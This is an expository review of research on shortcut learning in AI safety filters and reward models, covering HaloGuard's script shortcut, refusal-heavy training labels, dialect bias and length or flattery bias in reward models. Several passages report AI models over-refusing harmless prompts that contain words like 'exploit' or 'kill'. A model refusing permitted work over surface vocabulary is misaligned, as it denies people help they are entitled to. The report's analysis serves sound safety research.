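*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model for prompts. Language models wrote its training data to fill 2,940 narrow subcategories of harmful and harmless requests. In early tests, translated harmful prompts got past the guard model much more often than English ones. One early version of the data included translations of only the harmful examples. The guard model trained on that version classified harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", as unsafe with near certainty.

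The graph for this version contains the path recorded label → translation → script. Every text in a non-Latin script was harmful, so the overlap condition failed. A filter that flagged harmful requests plus anything in Chinese would have made no more mistakes on the training data than one that correctly judged the intent of every prompt. Non-Latin script was also common in the data and much easier to detect than intent. Anyone who drew the graph could have predicted the shortcut and its direction, but the report says the developers learned of it from the early version. The same reasoning applies to harmless French or Spanish text, though the report describes the error only for non-Latin scripts.

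The developers repaired the data by including both harmful and harmless examples in each language. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmless counterparts that kept the topic and the sensitive vocabulary but had a legitimate purpose. Arson, for example, was paired with fire investigation. Translation models then translated both members of each pair into 46 languages. This was meant to stop sensitive words and writing systems from predicting the label.

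The table shows the results for the smaller of the two models:

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

The developers call the fix "only partial" and say that every group does much worse than English, but the 4.3% English rate they use for comparison comes from a different set of benchmarks. Their overall averages match what the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set, would produce if the English rate were 22.1%. If the rates do come from that test set, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts fare about as well as English ones, and the original shortcut has largely gone. The Indic figure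 would then cover only Hindi, and the Southeast Asian figure only Thai.

The developers' explanation for the remaining errors, a shortage of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, doesn't fit their own numbers. The other non-English groups in the table have even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples should also make a filter more likely to call text harmless. Language does still predict the label in the released data, but English text is now more likely to be labelled harmful than text in other languages. The graph therefore implies slightly too few flags in Hindi and Thai, whereas the filter produced too many. The filter may understand these two languages less well, but that alone wouldn't explain why it errs towards flagging text as harmful. A model five times as large still wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless Hindi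 text and 52.6% of harmless Thai text.

HaloGuard's smaller model had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best competitor, but the report doesn't show how much the twins contributed, because the developers didn't train a version without them. The training data also differed from that of other filters in ways that could have affected the score. It included many everyday harmless prompts, and the developers imitated the style of real prompts, some of them from the training portions of the benchmarks.

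A twin is also not a strict counterfactual example, because the purpose of a request affects how people phrase it. HaloGuard's harmless twins take one of nine angles, such as legal, historical or journalistic, and a classifier could learn to treat the typical language of those angles as a sign of harmlessness. The developers tried to limit such problems by using the same formats and framings for both members of a pair.

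Translation can also unbalance the data, because models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. The developers report losing 5% to 20% of harmful examples this way in a typical language. If a language starts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, losing 20% of the harmful ones leaves a set that is 44% harmful. One safeguard nearly caused a much larger imbalance. A language model checked whether each harmful translation had kept its meaning, and in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. At that rate, the check would have cut the harmful share of the Amharic data from half to about 3%, making Amharic a sign of harmlessness. The developers switched the check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

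### Refusals as a sign of harmlessness

Refusal habits affect response filters even more directly. Developers usually get harmless responses to harmful prompts from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it, which tend to comply. The graph implies that almost every refusal in the dataset will be labeled harmless.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) audited how often refusals are labeled harmless in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled harmful. Guards trained on these sets relied on refusal language more than guards trained on more varied safe responses did.

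The data lack variety. Relabelling wouldn't help, because a plain refusal is harmless and most of these labels are probably right. Aegis2, the source of the more varied data, includes 5,200 model-written safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help rather than just declining. The comparison doesn't prove that this variety made the difference, because the guards also had different developers and underlying models.

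*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language models used as safety judges can also be swayed by surface features that merely accompany safe answers. If such a judge labels the training data, its shortcuts affect the labels, and a filter can learn them even when refusals and harm are well balanced in the dataset.

### Sensitive words and over-refusal

A model's writing habits can also differ between harmful and harmless prompts. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands, such as "Write a blog post". The five items most strongly associated with the harmless label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with harm made up 34.4% of the average harmful prompt and 16.5% of the average harmless one.

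The researchers made meaningless prompts, which a filter should accept, by stringing together random words from the harm-associated list. WildGuard rejected these prompts more often as they got longer, and more often than prompts made from other random words. The researchers then tried to cancel the shortcut without retraining the filter. They shuffled the words of each test prompt to destroy its meaning, scored the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, this correction raised the share of WildGuard's flags that were right from 69.2% to 75.0%, averaged over six test sets. But the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, because the words had also been helping it detect harm.

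However, some evidence suggests that not every filter trained on WildGuardMix reacts to sensitive words. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and harmful prompts for contrast. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a filter trained on WildGuardMix to reason about each prompt wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless ones.

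However, XSTest may be an easy test for filters trained on this data. Tasawong and colleagues found that its harmless prompts contain about the same mix of safe-sounding and harm-associated words as WildGuard's harmless training prompts, so the question shortcut could produce the right answer on XSTest. Phrasing can't be the whole explanation, since XSTest's harmful prompts have a similar mix of words and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them.

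*The Illusion of Intent* examined probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state. On the full prompts, the probes ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Without the telling words, they ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one less than 10% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the remaining signal led the probes to rank prompts in the wrong order more often than chance.

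Chat models that decide for themselves whether to refuse show the same pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts with equivalent meaning but no such terms. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one suspect word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the models rely on the words themselves.

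Zhang and colleagues also added sensitive words to harmless prompts that a model almost never refused. Adding one of the ten words with the strongest effect raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding a neutral word. This result is harder to interpret because the model treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all of its refusals, so it may have been responding to a changed meaning and not to a shortcut.

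False alarms like these can lead companies to change their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The original false alarms may have come from sensitive vocabulary or from broad rules about which topics to block.

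### Dialect, from labelling models to image filters

Recorded labels remain linked to dialect when language models replace crowdworkers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on short messages with the same content in standard English and African American English. On average, the models called the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often. Eighteen of the 19 showed a difference in this direction, and all 19 judged that version angry more often. A vote among such models would keep the bias, because most of them make the same mistake.

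The test used only 20 pairs of messages, which Törnberg created by applying documented features of the dialect, and no one trained a filter on the resulting labels. The pairs do rule out differences in topic as an explanation for the results. A second experiment, which changed only a person's name in a short biography, found much smaller effects. Names associated with Black people raised judgements of aggressiveness by about one percentage point, and every model rated people with these names as slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the biases that are easiest to audit, such as name discrimination in hiring, but mostly haven't corrected bias against dialect.

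The August 2026 audit of text-to-image filters by Kim and colleagues also tested whether filters react to dialect or just to unfamiliar text. GPT-5.4 produced the audit's 23,080 dialect prompts by rewriting 4,616 standard English ones. For comparison, the researchers added random typos to the standard English prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until a separate model that measures similarity in meaning rated the misspelled prompt as far from the original as the dialect version.

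The next table shows how much each change raised the false-alarm rate of the older open-source filter on harmless prompts, in percentage points:

| Dialect | Effect of dialect | Effect of matched typos |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 |

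Typos had almost no effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the false alarms. The cause is less clear for OpenAI's moderation service, which caught 3.1 points fewer of the toxic prompts when they were written in African American English, with typos accounting for 1.2 points of that drop. A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 15 points more of the toxic prompts in that dialect, but matched typos made it catch fewer.

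Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to dialect features and not to unfamiliar text in general, and they cite Indian English as further evidence. However, the Indian English versions were also the closest to the originals, so a small effect is not surprising. GPT-5.4's dialect versions also sound more casual than the originals, and one prompt about a skateboarder gained "a sick jump trick and stuff". The typo control doesn't change the tone, so a second control in casual standard English would have helped separate the effect of tone from that of dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, though a translation back into standard English suggested that the meaning had survived. GPT-5.4 also refused to rewrite some toxic prompts, and the researchers kept only those it had rewritten in all five dialects, so the test may leave out some of the worst content.

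The researchers then trained their own filters on different mixtures. When they trained only on standard English, false-alarm rates in the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points, though the gap varied a lot between training runs. The gap was 0.1 points when 1% of the training data was in dialect, and it disappeared when all six varieties had equal shares. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the dominance of standard English in training data.

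A correlation between dialect and the label can't have caused the gap in the first of these filters, because its training data contained no dialect. The gap probably arose because the harmless prompts came from a collection of image captions and the toxic ones from a benchmark of risky prompts. A filter could learn that caption style means harmless, and rewriting a caption in dialect would remove part of that style. This would explain why almost all the extra errors were false alarms. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a graph with a node for prompt source would predict it, unlike a table of labels by dialect.

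### Foreseen or found by accident

| Shortcut | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words such as "make" | Qwen3Guard's developers anticipated it and wrote pairs to prevent it |
| Sensitive vocabulary | HaloGuard's developers designed the twins against it, after earlier research on over-refusal |
| Source of the unsafe examples | TWGuard's developers anticipated it when they saw how uneven their two sources were |
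| Non-Latin script | HaloGuard's developers found it in an early version of the filter |
| Refusals to translate, stored as harmless prompts | HaloGuard's developers discovered it when a Swahili refusal passed a check for English phrases |
| Refusal language in responses | Feng and colleagues counted labels, stated a hypothesis, then tested existing guards |
| Questions and commands | Tasawong and colleagues counted words, then tested existing guards |
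| Dialect | Törnberg and Kim and colleagues looked for it because earlier filters had shown it |

Developers mostly anticipated shortcuts already well known from other classifiers, and none of these reports describes deriving them from a causal graph. The script shortcut was at least as easy to derive as the others, but it came from a step that HaloGuard's developers had added to fix a different failure. The refusal audit comes closest to a prediction from the data, because one can derive its hypothesis from the label counts and the way developers produce responses, without knowing the guards' errors. But the guards already existed, and Feng and colleagues published the hypothesis together with the results.

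## Can causal graphs predict what reward models will reward?

A safety filter learns from judgements of single texts, whereas a reward model learns from choices between texts. In a common set-up, someone writes a prompt, language models supply two answers, and the same person picks the better one. Developers fit the reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so a feature that both answers share can't predict the choice by itself. Topic can predict the label in toxicity data, but two answers to the same prompt are usually on the same topic, so it cancels out. Topic can still affect which other features people prefer, since they want a shorter answer when they ask for a summary than when they ask for a story. Length, tone and formatting often differ between the two answers, so they can predict the choice.

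### The annotator's objective

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) presented an early causal graph of preference learning, in work on simulated robots. The graph separates features that determine the true reward from nuisance features that accompany them, and includes unobserved human noise that affects people's choices. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The reward model ranked 97.6% of new test comparisons correctly, but a robot trained against it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In the training data, the spoon almost always approached from the front. The reward model had learned to favour moving the spoon backwards rather than towards the mouth, so it gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the patient's head. The researchers worked this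 out after seeing the robot fail.

A graph of preference data for language models needs more arrows:

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| annotator's objective → prompt | Someone probing for harm writes different prompts from someone who wants help |
| annotator's objective → recorded choice | These people also judge answers by different standards |
| prompt → answers | Models respond to what the person wrote |
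| answering models → answers | Each model has a typical length, style and dialect |
| answers → recorded choice | The annotator reads both answers and picks one |
| annotator's state → recorded choice | Working conditions may change what an annotator favours |

The last arrow is a hypothesis from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which argues that the effect is plausible and testable but doesn't demonstrate it. Selection can also enter the graph. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that hidden confounding is especially troublesome when answers or choices are missing for reasons related to their content, as they would be if people skipped comparisons in which both answers were bad.

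The first two arrows make the annotator's objective a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, illustrate this with medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also tend to prefer technical answers. Suppose 80% of doctors but only 30% of other people prefer the more technical of two answers about a drug. If doctors write 90% of the prompts about that drug, the technical answer wins 75% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). If developers instead assigned the prompts at random to a population that was 20% doctors, it would win 40%. The fitted difference in score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the technical answer's share of wins. This is 1.10 in the first case and −0.41 in the second, so the reward model would learn opposite preferences from the same two groups.

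The first figure isn't a mistake if doctors go on asking most of these questions. It becomes one when patients start asking them.

### When choices reveal causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each prompt and pair of answers like a treatment in a medical trial. They want to know how people would choose if shown a given pair, whoever they are and whatever they would have typed themselves. Three conditions together allow developers to read this off the recorded choices:

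1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that this person makes when shown this prompt and these answers.
2. No unobserved confounding: the prompt and answers that people see are unrelated to how they would choose.
3. Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of being shown.

Self-written prompts violate the second condition, because the objective that shapes the prompt also shapes the choice. Random assignment of prompts would restore it.

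No dataset of text can meet the third condition literally, since almost every prompt and answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that choices depend on a limited number of underlying features, such as truthfulness, tone and length, and require only that every combination of these features can occur. Even that is hard to satisfy, because complete answers are rarely short and questions about work tend to get formal replies.

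If developers know each annotator's objective, they can deal with the confounding by analysing each objective separately. But all the combinations must then occur in the data for each objective, which is least likely when the objective strongly shapes the prompts. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model may still generalise when some fail, particularly if its data come from several sources.

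### What happens when overlap runs out

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this in two experiments. The first used UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labeled every comparison using a true reward that they defined as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. The ordinary test had the same correlation as the training data, while the reversed test always paired a more truthful answer with one that followed instructions better.

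| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is closest to real data. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would hardly notice a problem in any row.

The reason is that a reward model can learn the relative importance of two qualities only from comparisons in which they conflict. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the share of such comparisons is

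1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. This gives 50% at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. An ordinary test set contains just as few conflicts as the training data, so mistakes on them barely affect the average.

The columns differ by 4.8 points even when the correlation is zero, so the correlation explains only part of the gap between them. Reversed comparisons are probably harder anyway, because the two qualities partly offset each other and leave the answers with similar rewards. The effect of the correlation is the fall of 6.7 points down the last column. Both qualities count towards the true reward, so neither is a shortcut. But a cue that should have no weight poses the same problem, because a reward model can learn to ignore it only from comparisons in which the cue and quality disagree.

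The second experiment tested confounding by the annotator's objective. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which one set of prompts asks for assistance and the other tries to provoke harmful behaviour. Annotators judged the first set by helpfulness and the second by harmlessness. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels that judge each set by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the two kinds of label in different proportions and told the reward model which objective applied to each comparison. The table shows their simplest design and an adversarial one, which they trained to discard information about the type of prompt:

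| Training examples whose prompt matches the objective | Simplest, matched test | Simplest, swapped test | Adversarial, matched test | Adversarial, swapped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

When every prompt matched its objective, these two designs and a third one all scored below 55% on swapped cases, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial design helped when some prompts were mismatched, but it did slightly worse than the simplest model when none were. Replacing a tenth of the matched examples with mismatched ones raised the adversarial design's accuracy on swapped cases by 5.4 points.

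The theory implied this failure before anyone trained a model, though the researchers had built its cause into the data. They didn't predict which features the models would wrongly rely on. The reward models were small networks that took fixed outputs from Llama 3 8B as input, so a fully trained reward model might do better. But the researchers also gave their models the annotator's objective, which real preference datasets rarely record.

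The same kind of confounding could contribute to over-refusal. If almost everyone who mentions malware in the training data is probing for harm and judging answers by harmlessness, the data contain little evidence of what a security engineer asking the same question would prefer.

### Why longer answers win

Several paths connect an answer's length to the recorded choice. Thoroughness influences both, because thorough answers tend to be longer and people tend to like them. The prompt can also influence both. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes ask for a long answer, and it leaves open whether people's preferences are ever entirely independent of length. Annotators may also favour long answers for their length alone, which would add a direct arrow from length to choice.

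In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treated length as a confounder in a causal graph of preference data, and suggested that annotators preferring longer text might be one source of reward models' length bias. They had already scored 4,000 answers with a reward model and found that scores rose with length, so their graph explains a known bias.

The arrows have different implications for padding. Adding empty words to an answer should win people over if they like length itself, but not if they like thoroughness. Even in the second case, a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of thoroughness would reward the padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested padding and four other cues: lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one cue, then rewrote the result to remove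 it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, which reduces the risk that a reward model reacts to the rewriting and not to the cue. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue.

The reward models scored the padded answer higher in 60.1% of pairs. Averaged over all five cues, the strength of a cue correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. On the whole, then, the cues themselves made the reward models more likely to choose an answer, but did not have this effect on people.

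Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was the recorded choice 54.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people in about 15% of the pairs that tested lists and more than half of those that tested jargon, although the training data percentages alone would suggest that lists were the much bigger problem. People like lists too, so the imbalance toward lists in the data mostly reflected a real preference.

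Poor overlap between the rewritten answers and the training data may explain the trouble with jargon. One rewritten answer said that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", and ordinary preference data probably contains few answers that extreme. If moderate jargon usually accompanies expertise in the training data, the data gives a reward model little evidence that heavy jargon is bad. A graph that included expertise as a cause of both jargon and choice would at least have raised this possibility, but the researchers measured the models' preferences before they measured the imbalances.

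Part of the link between length and quality is real, so removing the link has a downside. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two ways to remove it. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favour the longer answer.

Answers can grow longer even without preference data, because the scoring rule itself can favour length. The same paper cites a case in which developers trained a language model against written checklists. Items that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

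*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths questions, whose answers can be short or long and equally correct. An older model favoured wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can penalise them. The paper describes this as overcorrection and cites evidence that existing techniques for removing length bias often go too far. A causal graph containing only prompts, answers and annotators would predict that reward models favour long answers. To predict the direction of the bias in a current reward model, the graph would also need to include what the model's developers did about length.

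### Dialect as a hard test

The toxicity data suggest a simple graph for dialect. If annotators react badly to African American English, they should choose answers in standard English, and the reward model should learn to do the same. This graph predicts that every reward model trained on such choices will penalize African American English on every task.

The tests by Mire and colleagues at first seem to confirm it. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translated text, 12 of them significantly, and accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. Even when the prompt was in the dialect, the models gave higher scores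 to replies in standard English.

But the results were mixed on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six reward models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant preference. These texts differ from normal preference data because they were mostly social media posts and the models scored them without a prompt. The machine translations have problems too. Speakers who checked one set of the rules rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and the translated answers contain odd spellings such as "rememba" and "deh owner of deh device".

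One of Mire and colleagues' examples shows how this could mislead. The prompt asks for a partner's iPhone PIN, the better answer is a refusal, and the worse one is "1234". A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored "1234" higher after translation into the dialect. The translation added many unusual spellings to the refusal and left "1234" unchanged. A reward model that penalized unusual spelling but was otherwise unaffected by the dialect would make the same error.

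The graph itself also has a problem. Annotators can teach a reward model to dislike a dialect only if they see comparisons in which one answer uses it, and language models usually write both answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues estimated how closely the training data of 13 of these reward models resembled African American English. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for text that people had written in the dialect. The annotators may well be prejudiced against the dialect, but they saw few comparisons in which their choices could show it.

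Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both dialects and followed by the same correct answer. The next table gives the average score with the standard English problem minus the average score with the African American English one:

| Task or reward model | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
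| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |
| Reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B | +0.41 |
| Reward model built on the instruction-tuned version | −0.19 |

The effects were small, and their direction changed with the task and with the starting model's prior training. Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in standard English texts.

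The simple graph doesn't predict these reversals, but they are weaker evidence about preferences than they seem. In the reasoning test, the dialect is in the prompt and the answer never changes. The Bradley–Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could score every answer to a dialect prompt five points lower and still make the same choices. The penalty would also have no effect in the idealised training described earlier, because rescaling the probabilities for each prompt removes it. The differences show that the reward models' scores are sensitive to dialect, but not that the models would favour an answer in one dialect over the same answer in another.

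The single-word test keeps the prompt fixed, but it compares words with different meanings. The dialect list includes "lil" and "wanna", and the standard English list includes "Calculate" and "regardless", which are odd answers to the question in any dialect. The human-written pairs are therefore still the most relevant evidence, and the reward models differed in which dialect they scored higher on those pairs.

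### What the starting model contributes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. A causal graph could have predicted this disagreement only if it included a node for the language model on which each reward model was built.

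Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before any reward training. When they trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and persisted. A causal graph of the preference data is the same for both families, so it can't predict this difference.

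In the extended graph, the recorded choices and the starting model both influence the scores. The choices should matter most where the data contain many relevant comparisons, as they do for lists. Where there are hardly any, as for dialect, the scores should depend more on the starting model and on whatever the dialect resembles, such as casual tone or misspelling. The graph therefore implies that reward models will disagree about dialect, as they do on the human-written pairs. But this explanation is post hoc, and the 17 reward models also differ in their preference data, which could cause the disagreement too.

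Predicting the direction of each model's preference is harder, and the starting model's probabilities seem to be a poor guide on their own. Elle found that all nine of the base models tested assign lower probability to African American English than to standard English with the same meaning. If reward models inherited this preference, those built on such models would all penalise the dialect, but more of Mire and colleagues' reward models favoured it than disfavoured it in the human-written pairs. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two projects tested mostly different models.

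Elle trained no models, and Christian and colleagues studied values rather than dialect. Combining their approaches would test the extended graph directly. A researcher could train reward models from two different starting models on the same comparisons, then gradually add pairs of answers that differ only in dialect, both written by speakers of the dialect. If the graph is right, the two reward models should score dialect differently at first and converge as pairs are added.

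## Does training on counterfactual examples remove shortcuts from safety filters?

Adding pairs of texts that differ in only one way is the most direct way to repair a safety filter's training data. Doing so has weakened some shortcuts, but some edits have strengthened the link between identity terms and harm.

### Two kinds of edit

Suppose the members of an online community often write about chess and also quarrel a lot, so in a dataset of their posts and other people's, chess predicts harm. A developer can edit a hostile post in two ways:

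| Version | Text | Topic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Nobody wants you in our chess club" | Chess | Harmful |
| Attribute edit | "Nobody wants you in our tennis club" | Tennis | Harmful |
| Label edit | "Everybody wants you in our chess club" | Chess | Harmless |

The shortcut comes from the path topic ← community → hostility → text → recorded label. The developer chooses the topic in an attribute edit and the hostility in a label edit. Either choice removes the arrow from community to the chosen variable.

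These cuts apply only to the copies, so the copies have to offset the correlation in the originals. Suppose 80 of 100 chess posts and 20 of 100 tennis posts are harmful. If every post gets an edited copy, of either kind, half the posts on each topic are harmful. But if the developer only adds harmless copies of harmful posts, 44% of the chess posts and 17% of the tennis posts are harmful, so chess still predicts harm.

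Attribute edits protect only against cues that the developer has listed, but label edits can work against cues that nobody has noticed. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give the example "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". "Free" is common in negative book reviews, so a classifier treats it as evidence of a negative review. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" creates a positive review that still contains "free". Their program made such edits by swapping words for their antonyms, and classifiers trained with these edits were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate on reviews that people had edited.

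Neither kind of edit corrects wrong labels. In graph A above, annotators wrongly flag 20% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in the other. If a developer adds a copy of every post rewritten into the other dialect and keeps the original label, 12.5% of the harmless posts in each dialect are labeled harmful, so dialect no longer predicts the label but the mistakes remain. If annotators label the copies afresh, the rates return to 20% and 5% and the shortcut survives. Label edits could even strengthen the shortcut, because an editor asked to make a wrongly flagged post "harmless" might remove the dialect.

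According to the graph, then, augmentation should remove a shortcut under these conditions:

- The edits go in both directions.
- Label edits cover all the features that make a text harmful, because any feature the editors leave alone will look irrelevant.
- The editing itself adds nothing to the text that predicts the label.
- The copies have the right labels.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

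Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A review took about five minutes. The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for BERT and for a simple word-based classifier:

| Training data | Word-based, original | Word-based, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
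|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training BERT on both original and edited reviews improved its accuracy on text from other sources, which is a more informative test than edited reviews, where improvement is expected. It was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all originals, and it gained about 4 points on both Yelp reviews and tweets. Words like "horror" and "romantic" also stopped predicting sentiment, because editors had no reason to change them. The researchers designed the procedure to have this effect, though they didn't name the words in advance.

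The benefit did not carry over to judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs, about four-fifths of them edits. The model did no better on MNLI than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, and it did worse on a test that adds an irrelevant negation to every pair. Edited copies repeat most of the original wording, so the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct phrases as the ordinary set. Adding the edits did help compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone. But if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, a developer might as well collect new ones.

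Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let μ be a feature's average value among original examples labelled +1 and −μ its average among those labelled −1. If an editor flips the label but leaves the feature alone, the feature points the wrong way in the copy. Over originals and copies together,

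average of (feature × label) = ½μ + ½(−μ) = 0

Training on counterfactual examples makes a filter rely less on features that the editors didn't change. Developers want this for shortcuts, but it happens equally to valid features. In Joshi and He's simplified linear model, augmentation does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal. For example, if editors made abusive posts harmless only by removing insults, a filter could learn to ignore other signs of hostility left in the posts.

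Joshi and He then tested this by training RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time. A model trained only on edits that inserted words was 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. Training on more types of edit improved results on MNLI, even with the same number of examples. Joshi and He were explaining failures that others had already reported, but they derived this consequence before testing it.

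The edits also strengthened the negation shortcut, because they made negation a better predictor of contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with the edits and 63.3% without them.

Better pretraining seems to reduce the benefit of counterfactual examples. With small training sets of equal size, counterfactual edits made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

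If the problem is that edits are too narrow, larger edits should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to film reviews. In some tests, the resulting reviews were better training data than reviews that people had edited minimally.

### Making sexist and hateful posts harmless

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) compares BERT filters trained with and without label edits. It tests them on tweets that mention gender or another identity, and on HateCheck, a public set of short test cases. False alarms are the share of harmless texts that a filter flags, and misses are the share of sexist or hateful texts that it doesn't flag.

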